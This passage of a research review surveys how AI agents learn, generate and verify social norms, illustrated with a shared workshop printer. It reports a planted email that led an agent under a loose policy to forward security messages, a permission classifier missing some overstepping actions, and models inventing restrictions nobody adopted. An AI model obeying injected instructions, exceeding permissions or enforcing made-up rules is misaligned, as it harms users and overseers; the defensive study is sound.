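The allocation norms are most like the workshop's problem because they govern something scarce. They limit how many agents may use a zone, reserve doors or seats for agents with a certain shirt colour, or set the order in which seats fill up.

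The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At every step it chooses an action and writes down its current guess about the norm and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. The researchers then freeze the guess and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

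| Agent | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Allocation norms only, café | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 30.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 48.5% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 90.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
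| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, better version | 12.7% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 84.8% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% | 67% | 100% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The strongest models' performance dropped only slightly in new places, which suggests that they had learned more than a memorised route.

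Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best result. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person does better than Opus 5.

The reinforcement learning agents did badly even after training for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they reached nearly all their goals in the café but rarely complied with the norm. With penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of the café tests they only waited. An agent could likewise avoid breaking a norm about long print jobs by never starting a print, so the test also requires it to finish the task.

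The results for single families are less certain. The allocation column is based on 33 tests of 11 norms, with one learning phase for each norm. That is too little data to show whether Opus 5, with 10 successes, or GPT-5.6 Sol, with 16, is better at learning how a group shares things.

### Learning from one's own sanctions

The models that learned did so mostly in the first 50 steps. After that, their guesses hardly improved, although they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Guesses improved most after the newcomer broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Human participants, by contrast, said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

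In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents had to stay more than 6 squares from anyone in a different group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents came within 6 squares of someone in a different group 173 times without a sanction. Every violation in NormGym brings a red X, so an observer who knew this could have rejected the guess after a single such move. The model revised its guess only after its own next violation.

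The design may exaggerate this difference. According to the appendix, the prompt describes the newcomer's own sanctions in words but shows other agents' sanctions only as marks in the picture. The memory of past steps also records whether the newcomer was sanctioned, so its own sanctions are easier to look back on. Even so, the finding is a problem for the workshop, because an agent that learns mainly from its own violations has to start a few unwelcome prints before it learns the regulars' custom.

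The models' final guesses also contained norms that didn't exist. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the rules in these guesses. Of the rules Opus 5 guessed, 43% were unsupported additions and 29% restated the task. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's own rules, 34% were correct or partly correct. For one norm about the shape of a queue, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several off-limits areas. If the workshop agent stored a guess like that in its norm base, it would enforce restrictions that nobody had adopted.

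NormGym offers some evidence against the claim that models only imitate. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as waiting after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six and never named the habit as the norm. On one of the other two, which banned using a door, it mistook the pauses for queueing and giving way, and missed the ban.

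This result is compatible with the one from the debate. Wynn and colleagues' module averages cover GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model, and here it was tested only on norms it had already mastered. Stronger models may be more selective, but eight norms are too few to tell.

### Training for normative competence

If models are poor at this because they have had little practice, training should help. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the remaining 17. They trained it separately for each family, so it had always practised on similar norms. They tried four exercises:

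| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before → after | Joint success in NormGym afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| choose a permitted action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| both choose and judge | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model had no joint successes. After training on exercises that each covered part of the skill, the model improved greatly at each exercise but only slightly at learning a new norm in the café. Even the best result was only 7 successes in 51 tests (13.7%). The model's guesses still hardly changed when it saw others obey the norm or receive sanctions. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a larger model, which might have improved more.

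### Meeting the same situation again

An agent in a real group interacts with its members more than once. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether models improve over repeated conversations. Their scenarios use real norms from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a model has to get something from a character who doesn't explain the relevant norms and grants the request only if the model observes them. A second model then scores the conversation at 1 if the first model observed every norm, 0 if it observed only some, and −1 if it committed a faux pas.

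The most effective method was a reflective memory. After each conversation, the model writes down the norms it infers from the transcript and the score, and it reads the most relevant notes before the next conversation. This raised Gemma 4 E4B's average score from 0.13 to 0.34 and Qwen3 8B's from −0.17 to 0.01. Revising the notes at every turn improved scores less consistently, probably because the models recorded too many passing impressions.

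Some of this gain came from practice at the same scenario, since the first note a model retrieved was always about the scenario it was repeating. In scenarios the models hadn't seen, the notes raised scores by only 0.12 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3 8B. Memory's success here is compatible with its failure in the debate, because the model received raw transcripts there, while reflective memory prompts it to extract norms from its experience, much as the Infer + Edit module does.

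Liu and colleagues also found that, in two of the three model families, smaller models wrote notes about as close to the true norms as larger models did, but the larger models behaved better. They infer that small models have more trouble using norms than finding them. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have the opposite problem, since in NormGym it followed norms well once it knew them. Liu and colleagues' models are much smaller, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so both findings may be right. But their measure of resemblance can't distinguish a correct norm from a vague remark on the same topic. For example, in one Japanese scenario, the norm was that the host gives a short welcome speech before business begins, and the model wrote that guests should respect the host's pacing.

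### Do invented norms make models look worse than they are?

Much of what the workshop's regulars expect, such as taking turns and clearing up afterwards, is common in many places and described in a model's training data. The workshop agent is unlikely to meet a rule like the ban on moving during odd-numbered turns. One could object that tests with such invented norms keep a model from using what it learned in training, which is its main advantage, and so understate how well it would behave in an ordinary workshop.

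Liu and colleagues ran a rough check by turning 15 real norms into unfamiliar ones, for example by replacing respect for seniors with respect for children. Without notes, Gemma 4 E4B averaged −0.42 on these, against 0.13 on real norms. So the objection is right that unfamiliar norms lower the scores, although many of these norms contradicted what the model had learned, which makes them harder than norms it has simply never seen. With reflective memory the score rose to −0.03, a gain of 0.39, compared with a gain of 0.21 on the real norms. Experience seems to help at least as much when the model can't rely on its training, but 15 scenarios are too few to be sure, and the improvement from one episode to the next was not statistically significant.

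The objection concerns how well a model behaves overall, whereas these experiments test whether it can learn from the group. A model that already knows people take turns will do well in the workshop without learning anything there, but it will do badly where the group differs from what it has read. For example, if the regulars keep the printer free on Thursday afternoons for a school class, the agent can't work that out from general knowledge of queues.

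In other ways the toy worlds are easier than a workshop. NormGym has one norm, which never changes, and every violation brings an immediate, unmistakable sanction. In a workshop, someone may complain an hour later about something else, or sigh because the print failed and not because the agent broke a norm. But a workshop agent can ask the manager whether its guess is right, which the newcomer in NormGym can't do. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it knew the norm, which suggests that asking would help.

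These scores may soon be out of date. Opus 5 was the strongest model in NormGym, and none of these experiments tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon as newcomers. The jump from 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.3% for Opus 5 is a reason to expect newer models to score higher, but they could do so by learning faster from being sanctioned themselves rather than by watching others.

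## How does a language model generate a missing norm, and how can the norm be checked before use?

Deriving a norm from precedents or inferring one from behaviour takes records that a new workshop doesn't have. A language model can still propose a norm for Jonas's 30-hour print within seconds, because people have written a great deal about sharing equipment. Such a proposal, called a generated norm, may be sensible but not suit this workshop, so the agent should check it before acting on it.

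### From a gap to a stored norm

The process has eight steps, and each can fail.

| Step | On Wednesday at 10:00 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the gap | None of N1 to N4 settles a 30-hour job | A model that reads its norms in a prompt answers as if one of them applied |
| Describe the situation | 30 hours, named owner, three people waiting | The description leaves out that Jonas has an exhibition tomorrow |
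| Retrieve related norms | N3 on short jobs, N4 on shared tools | The search misses N4, which doesn't mention printing |
| Ask for a candidate | The model proposes that long jobs wait while others queue | The candidate is vague or suits a different kind of place |
| Translate it | A prohibition on starting jobs over 8 hours while the queue isn't empty | The model never said what "long" means, so the agent guesses |
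| Check it | The agent compares it with N1 to N4 and with the records it keeps | An unfair norm passes because it is consistent and enforceable |
| Act | The agent holds Jonas's job | The queue empties during the check, so the norm no longer applies |
| Store or discard it | The agent saves the norm for the next long job | A norm that suited one Wednesday becomes permanent |

An agent with a formal norm base can reliably detect a gap, but it must also determine when to query the model. In the design by Dam and colleagues, the conditions for choosing a plan can include a query to a language model. For example, a coding agent can query the model about whether a feature is feasible before writing the code. The programmer adds each query by hand, so the model fills only the gaps the programmer foresaw. The workshop agent would need a general rule to query the model whenever N1 to N4 do not settle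 a case.

The description is risky because the model has no other information about the workshop, and some of the description may come from someone with a stake in the answer. If Jonas titles his job "urgent, approved by the manager" and the agent includes that title in the description, Jonas influences the norm that decides his own case.

Translation can also change what a norm means. In Dam and colleagues' example, a stored norm obliges one agent to test another's code for privacy leaks, but none of the norm's four fields marks it as an obligation. If the agent stored a permission in the same format, it could later mistake the permission for an obligation.

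### Learning norms from examples

Researchers first trained models on norms that people had written. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset published by Forbes and colleagues in 2020, contains norms about everyday situations written by crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks. About 94% of these workers lived in the United States. Models trained on such data could produce a norm for a new situation described in one sentence.

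*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) used norms from that dataset as prompts for 12,000 short stories. In each story, someone can reach a goal by following the norm or by breaking it. For example, a man who wants to tire out his dog can walk her on a leash for an hour or let her run loose. The researchers showed a model both actions and asked it for the norm that explained the difference. Human raters found 96% to 98% of the generated norms coherent, but only 69% to 74% relevant. The generated norms were also less specific than the ones people had written.

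Those models are long out of date, but a norm can still be coherent without being relevant. "Be considerate when you use shared equipment" is coherent, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to start Jonas's print.

Other projects produce verdicts on individual situations instead of norms. Delphi, as Savarimuthu and colleagues describe it, takes a one-sentence situation and returns a judgement such as "rude", "ok" or "expected". Work on the NormBank dataset similarly sorts situations into ok, expected and unexpected. If Delphi labelled a 30-hour print rude, the agent would have an answer for Jonas but no norm to apply to the next person. Delphi also judged each sentence without its context. A later system, ClarifyDelphi, was trained to generate questions about missing details, which here might include whether anyone is waiting.

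In 2024, Savarimuthu and colleagues proposed building these abilities into agents. They suggest three ways for an agent to question a model: describe the situation and ask which norm applies, supply a norm and ask whether it applies, or work towards an answer through a series of questions.

In their example, a robot called Rosie looks after a child under three, who asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie queries the model about whether fetching them would violate a norm. The model identifies two norms that it would violate, and Rosie queries it again for an alternative. The model generates one: safety scissors, with the mother's consent. Rosie then stores the new, more specific norms in its memory, where it can look them up without retraining the model.

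The mother's consent is a safeguard for this one request. But nobody reviews the norms Rosie stores, so a mistake in them would affect later requests too. The paper is a proposal and reports no test of Rosie.

### Agents that write norms for one another

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents CRSEC, a system that generates, checks and stores norms. The name comes from its four modules: Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance.

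In the creation module, a few agents called norm entrepreneurs write norms that fit their own characters. Each norm's record contains the norm in ordinary words, an importance score from 1 to 100, and a label for whether it describes what people usually do or prescribes what they should do. Two yes/no fields record whether the norm is active and whether it is valid. In the spreading module, an agent that notices a breach can start a conversation about it, and other agents can extract norms from what they hear and see.

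Before an agent adopts such a norm, the evaluation module has a language model answer four questions:

1. Does the norm match the conversation or thought it came from?
2. Is it different from every norm the agent already holds?
3. Is its label correct?
4. Is it free of conflict with the agent's other norms?

If any answer is "no", the norm stays inactive. The compliance module reminds the agent of its adopted norms when the agent plans its day and again when it acts, because the norms may have changed in between.

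Ren and colleagues placed ten agents in a simulated café for two days, in five runs. Some liked to smoke indoors or talk loudly, while others objected. By the end of every run, all ten had adopted norms against both and followed them. One smoker, Carlos, smoked at 9:00, apologised when another agent complained, and smoked again 12 minutes later. A second agent told him that the café banned smoking. At 9:17 the norm passed the four checks and entered his norm base, and the next day he reminded someone else of it.

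These results show that generated norms can spread and change what simulated agents do. They are weaker evidence that the checks work, because every run used the same setup and none left the checks out. Thirty people rated samples of the system's output on a 7-point scale. On average, they gave norm creation 6.44 and the four-question evaluation 5.14, and they complained that nearly every norm received an importance score between 80 and 100. An agent in CRSEC merges its norms into more general ones when their total importance passes a threshold. Because the scores are so similar, that total depends mostly on how many norms the agent has.

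The checks also don't test whether a norm is good. Five agents initially favoured tipping and five opposed it, but two of the three norm entrepreneurs were in favour. Tipping became the norm in all five runs. In a workshop with a similar system, two persistent members who print earrings might establish a norm that earrings always go first.

### A rule that someone can enforce

None of CRSEC's questions asks whether anyone could tell if an agent had broken the norm. Suppose the manager asks a language model for a norm to stop long prints from holding up the queue, and it replies:

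> Members should not monopolise the printer during busy periods. Staff will confirm whether the workshop was busy, and the equipment committee will review repeated breaches.

This reads like a real workshop rule, but the workshop has no equipment committee and keeps no record of what staff remember. If Jonas insists on Friday that nobody was waiting on Wednesday, the manager can't use the rule to settle the matter.

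In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) want every part of a rule to be grounded, meaning that it refers to people, actions and records that exist where the rule applies. In their restaurant example, a model wrote a fluent rule about shifts that relied on an "attendance system" the restaurant didn't have, although it did have logs of check-ins, check-outs and movements.

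The GNRS-Search method divides a rule into five slots. Here the fluent printer rule appears beside one that uses the agent's list of requests and the printer's log, which gives each job's owner, estimated length and start time.

| Slot | Rule that relies on testimony | Rule that relies on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: who and what the rule covers | members | the agent and every print request |
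| Trigger: when it applies | busy periods | a request for over 8 hours arrives while another is waiting |
| Norm: what it requires or forbids | do not monopolise the printer | do not start the job |
| Evidence: what shows a violation | what staff remember | the printer's log and the request list |
| Procedure: exceptions, enforcement and appeals | the committee reviews breaches | the manager compares the two records and may grant exceptions |

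Four of the slots roughly match fields already in N1 to N4. The evidence slot is new, and it is the one that would let the manager answer Jonas on Friday.

#### How the search works

GNRS-Search chooses the contents of the slots before it writes any prose. It collects candidates from rule templates, from the institution's list of roles, places and objects, from records of past events and from a language model. In the main test, the model added an average of 16.7 candidates per goal, and a filter discarded another 1.3 that referred to things the institution didn't have. In one experiment, the five slots had about 7, 4, 7, 6 and 9 candidates, giving over 10,000 possible rules.

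The program starts with one complete rule and proposes a change. It may replace the contents of a slot, adjust a number such as a time limit, swap the evidence, or change the trigger and evidence together. It then scores the new version:

score = w · φ − λ × (1 if the rule fails a feasibility test, otherwise 0)

Here φ is a list of measurements, such as how well the rule fits the goal, whether the records support it and whether its procedure is complete. The weights w set how much each measurement counts, and λ is the penalty for a rule that the institution couldn't carry out. The program accepts the change with this probability:

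probability of acceptance = min(1, exp((new score − old score) / 0.08))

It always accepts a change that raises the score. If replacing the printer's log with staff testimony lowered the score by 0.16, it would accept the change with probability exp(−2), or about 0.14. If the score fell by only 0.04, it would accept the change with probability 0.61.

Accepting some worse versions of a rule helps because two changes may improve it only in combination. For example, a trigger that refers to waiting requests may score badly until the evidence includes the request list. A program that rejected every lower-scoring version could get stuck before it made both changes.

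After 200 steps, a language model turns the selected structure into prose and polishes it. Another program rejects any rewording that drops a required person, action or record. Selecting the structure before writing the prose also makes translation easier for an agent, which could store the structure and show the prose to people.

#### What the test found

Kong and colleagues wrote 116 goals for settings such as restaurants, shops and farms. They used 16 for tuning, 88 for the main test, and 12 from an unfamiliar kind of setting for a separate test. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini generated the rules, and GPT-5.1 graded them without knowing which method had produced them, scoring specificity, executability, fluency, professional readability and faithfulness to the goal from 1 to 5. A separate program tested feasibility by checking how many of a rule's elements had support in the records.

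| Method | Average grade | Executability grade | Passed the feasibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 68.8% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Best of 8 attempts | 59.1% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| Self-critique and revision | 58.6% | 55.4% | 3.8% |
| GNRS-Search without the search | 63.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% |
| GNRS-Search without the model's candidates | 67.2% | 57.7% | 77.3% |
| GNRS-Search | 81.0% | 73.3% | 51.1% |

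The average grade rose from 68.8% with a plain prompt to 81.0% with GNRS-Search, but nearly half of the GNRS-Search rules failed the feasibility test. The model's candidates added useful detail, but some of it had no direct support in the records. In one rule about restaurant shifts, the records directly supported 4 elements, the program could infer 7 more, and 6 had no support. The rule scored 0.479 on the test, just below the required 0.5.

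The difference was smaller when three annotators judged the rules in an audit of 48 tasks. They rated 75.0% of the full method's rules executable, compared with 81.3% of the rules produced without the model's candidates, but they preferred the full method's rules overall. The feasibility test agreed with their judgements on 64% of tasks, so it is only a rough guide to whether people could enforce a rule.

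In the main test, the plain prompt listed the roles, places and actions in each goal but not the records, so the model had to guess what evidence existed. Kong and colleagues ran a second test with 53 tasks based on real policies, such as codes of conduct, and gave every method a list of the available evidence. Plain prompting then passed the feasibility test 62% of the time, and GNRS-Search passed every time. But another prompt in the main test produced no rules that passed, even though it listed the records and told the model not to invent others.

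#### How far to trust the grades

The rise to 81.0% depends on which model writes the rules. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini, plain prompting received a higher average grade than GNRS-Search, 84.1% against 81.5%. Plain prompting also led by about 4 points with Gemini Flash Lite and with Qwen3-235B. With these models, GNRS-Search ranked first only on a combined score that gave feasibility a weight of 20% and gave plain prompting zero for feasibility. Stronger models apparently need less help to write rules that a grader will rate highly.

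The scores also depend on the grader's instructions. Under the main rubric, a rule could earn full marks for executability if an organisation could implement it through ordinary information channels, which might include asking staff. A stricter rubric penalised generic evidence such as witness statements. Under this rubric, GNRS-Search scored 86.4% and plain prompting 64.9%.

One experiment suggests that the main rubric is not very sensitive to bad evidence. Kong and colleagues replaced the candidates for one slot at a time with candidates from other goals. The average grade fell from 49.7% to 45.0% when they replaced the norm candidates, but only to 48.5% when they replaced the evidence candidates. They take this to mean that different kinds of evidence can often support the same rule. It may also mean that the grader often failed to detect wrong evidence, which would be a serious weakness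 because the method is meant to prevent wrong evidence.

Human graders give the method some support. Three volunteers with research training scored 100 rules without knowing the source of each, and their ranking correlated with GPT-5.1's at 0.77. They gave GNRS-Search 4.20 out of 5 and plain prompting 3.44. On grounding alone, GNRS-Search scored 3.42, which was well above plain prompting (2.22) but no better than self-critique (3.43). Much of GNRS-Search's overall lead over self-critique came from readability and more complete procedures.

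The method also depends on an accurate description of the institution. Irrelevant entries in it lowered the average grade by 2.1 points, and incorrect ones lowered it by 9.7. If the workshop's request list still included cancelled jobs, a norm could cite the list correctly and still make Jonas wait for a cancelled job.

A perfectly grounded norm can still be unfair. "The longest job always goes first" can be applied using only the printer's log and the request list, and the manager could check compliance in a minute, but she would probably still object to it.

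### Rules that last for one task

Security researchers have tested generated norms, which they call policies. A policy is a set of permissions and prohibitions for an agent's tools, such as its email or file commands. Their systems generate a policy for each task because a fixed policy is awkward for an assistant that does many kinds of work. For example, the assistant should be allowed to send money when the user asks for a refund, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

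In Conseca, the version described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a language model writes the policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and some information that the developer trusts, and ordinary software enforces it. The model that writes the policy never receives incoming emails or web pages, so an attacker can't hide instructions there to change the policy. The workshop agent could take the same precaution by leaving Jonas's job title out of its question to the model.

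In a trial of 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that banned all changes to files and emails. A fixed policy that banned only deletion allowed it to complete 12.2, but also let it obey a planted email that told it to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked this forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca also sometimes blocked harmless steps, such as creating an empty file for a summary.

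*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds rules that depend on what the agent has already done. For a refund, the agent must first list the user's transactions, and may then send money only if the recipient and the amount appear in that list. If the user writes "complete the items on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a hole in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the to-do list.

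In the reported tests, agents under Sapien stayed within a few percent of the success rate of unrestricted agents. The security test measured how many attacks the policies would still allow if an attacker fully controlled the agent. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62% to 85% on another, which had longer tasks.

Other systems make the decision at different times. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), a model drafts policies from an app's documentation or code before the agent runs. When an action fails the check against these policies, the system asks the user or gives the agent guidance. An automatic check can also judge actions as they come up. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,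 that its permission classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

These are the best error rates available for generated rules that software enforces, but they measure something narrower than the workshop needs. Tiffany and colleagues want the policy to reflect the user's intent. They say that Sapien doesn't judge the request itself and that a vague request produces a broad policy. If Jonas asks for a 30-hour print, a policy that reflects his intent will permit it. The three people waiting didn't write the request, so the policy won't protect them unless the tool's documentation mentions the queue.

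### Other checks before the agent adopts a norm

A consistency check compares the new norm with the norm base. Suppose the model proposes a ban on jobs over 6 hours while anyone is waiting. For a 7-hour job, this ban conflicts with N3, which permits jobs of up to 8 hours. A program can find such conflicts if the norms are in logical form. CRSEC uses a language model to look for them instead, and its raters scored this check only in combination with the other three questions. Dam and colleagues plan a similar, still untested check on a language model's output.

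Repeated sampling means asking the model several times and selecting the best or most common answer. The evidence for it is mixed. In Kong and colleagues' test, choosing the best of eight structured drafts scored 59.1%, no better than a single draft at 59.3%. In Emelin and colleagues' test, having a separately trained classifier pick one of a model's 10 proposed actions raised the share of supposedly moral actions that followed the given norm from 69% to 86%. Sampling probably helps only if the selector can recognise a good answer. Agreement among the answers is also weak evidence about the workshop, because they all come from the same model and the same description, and the agent may have left Jonas's exhibition out of that description.

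Human approval is the only one of these checks that can give a generated norm the manager's authority. Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers show a policy to the user before the task starts, but their trial doesn't measure how well users catch mistakes. They also point out that people asked for confirmation too often grow tired and permit too much. The manager could reduce this burden by approving one norm about long jobs instead of ruling on each one. She would need to see how the norm would affect particular cases, such as the exhibition print, because it is easy to approve a norm that sounds sensible without thinking about such cases.

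A record of a norm's origin would show which model proposed it, when, from what description and who approved it. If the manager later learns that the request list was wrong on Wednesday, she can use the record to find every norm that relied on that list. Conseca keeps part of such a record by attaching a reason to each rule and letting developers log it. But the recorded reason may not match the rule. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the reason limits recipients to users on the work email list, while the rule accepts any address at the company. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch such mismatches and do not report how often they occur.

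A designer could also give generated norms lower priority than norms that people wrote. If the manager then permitted overnight prints, her norm would automatically override a generated ban on long jobs. Dam and colleagues' design comes close to this, because the model fills gaps in the explicit rules and the existing norms can block its answer. Priority would not help on Wednesday, however, because the manager has no norm on long jobs that could override the generated one.

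An expiry date would limit the damage there. The agent could apply its norm about long jobs until Friday, then delete it unless the manager adopts it. Policies in Conseca and Sapien already expire because each governs only one task, but their experiments don't compare this with keeping policies longer. Lower priority and expiry dates for stored norms are therefore still design proposals, and their effect on how often an agent acts on a bad norm hasn't been measured. An expiry date can also remove a good norm. If the manager is away on Friday, the norm lapses, and the next person with a 30-hour print faces the same gap as Jonas.

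## How often are a language model's norms right?

A generated norm can fit the norm base, be easy to enforce and still be wrong for the workshop. How far the agent should rely on such norms depends on how often they are wrong, and published scores for language models run from 0% to over 99%. The scores vary this much partly because the tests measure four different abilities:

- judging a described act, such as whether it was acceptable for Jonas to start a 30-hour print while three people waited
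- stating the relevant norm, for example that long jobs wait while others queue
- applying the norm unprompted, by holding the job when Jonas has asked only for a print
- reasoning consistently, so that an agent that forbids long jobs in one answer doesn't permit them in the next

A model can judge other people's conduct well and still ignore the same norm in its own plans.

### Judging what someone did

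*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pilot that used 80 generated stories about a family of four. Each story listed 6 to 30 events, such as someone entering a room or moving a tomato. Language models received each story with ten household norms and had to decide which norms it broke. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human judges 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%.

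ChatGPT-4's 86% is only about seven points higher than a program would have scored by always answering "no violation". ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that the judges found and raised a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases contained a violation, so that program would have scored about 79%. ChatGPT-4 also did worse on obligations (82.5%) than on prohibitions (90.25%). An agent that enforced N2 this way might often fail to notice that someone had left a print on the bed.

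Two years later, *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five newer models on 30 short stories and 30 four-panel comic strips of the same stories. The stories covered five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. In some versions a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In others a character broke it and met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. The hardest version involved a metanorm, which is a norm about enforcing other norms. In that version, a bystander scolded the offender and then scolded the other bystanders for not speaking up.

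After each story, the models answered eight questions, including what the norm was, whom it applied to and whether anyone had broken it. They averaged 95.33% on text and 83.58% on pictures. GPT-4o scored highest, with 98.75% on text and 92.5% on pictures. Across both formats, the median score was 95.8% for stories about violations but only 75% for those about metanorms. Six of the eight were yes/no questions, and the correct answer to these was "no" about 69% of the time, so the text scores are well above what a model would get by always answering "no".

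However, these norms are easy cases. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key, and two outside readers, one checking the stories about knocking and the other those about queueing, agreed with at least 95% of the answers. Few people dispute that littering is wrong, but the workshop's members might well argue about a 30-hour print. The drop from text to pictures also matters for an agent that watches the workshop through a camera, because it has no written description of the scene.

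### Predicting what people find appropriate

Surveys allow a broader test because they show how strongly people approve of an act and how much they disagree with each other. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), then asked models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

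GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. They were also closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

The comparison was uneven, because the models had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. Someone who thinks that singing on a bus is fine scores badly for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that ratings of appropriateness mostly reflect the shared standard and only partly personal preference. That is plausible, but nobody asked the participants to predict the average, so we don't know how well they would have done. The study shows that a model's estimate of American opinion is usually closer to the average than one American's own opinion is.

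Even the best models made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72, and 2.73 for reading in church, which they rated 6.43. The models' errors were also correlated, so if the workshop agent checked one model's norm against a second model, both might make the same mistake.

Accuracy about one country doesn't guarantee accuracy about others. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, three of the same researchers (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

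All four models underestimated how much the societies differed. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. The correlation between estimates and survey results, averaged over scenarios, ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation.

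The models did better on norms about kissing and flirting than on norms about talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, the models' knowledge is weakest on ordinary conduct, which is most of what happens in a workshop.

Asking models in the local language helped only a little, raising the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 in a trial with 16 societies and 30 scenarios. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had given different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced that difference, whether asked in English or Arabic.

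When the question named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own answers. A workshop agent in Lyon should therefore name the city when it asks a model for a norm, though the answer will probably still change less than it should. None of these surveys measures how norms differ between workshops in the same city.

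People may also hold agents and humans to different standards. In an experiment in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated ways of dividing money between a decision maker and a recipient. They rated the divisions as less appropriate when a language model decided on a person's behalf than when a human decided. The difference was small, but larger for stingy divisions (−0.163 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference) than for generous ones (−0.047).

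Sharing money in an experiment is very different from running a printer. But if the effect carries over, a norm that correctly describes what members tolerate from one another could still be too permissive for the agent. Members might accept another member starting a 12-hour print at noon but complain when the agent does it.

### Following a norm that nobody mentions

In all of these tests, the question shows that a norm is at stake, but Jonas's request contains no such hint. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a norm when asked only to run an errand.

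NormAct has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of errand. Each scene combines an errand with a picture of what the agent can see. In one, the agent has to go to a rubbish bin across the road, and the picture shows a pedestrian crossing. In another, it has to mop a floor, and the unstated norm is to put the mop back afterwards. In every scene, the agent can reach the goal whether it follows the norm or breaks it.

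A language model acts as the planner, turning the picture and the errand into a list of actions such as moving, taking an object, speaking to someone or waiting. Two separate checks then determine whether the actions reached the goal and whether they followed the norm, and neither gives credit for a stated intention to be polite.

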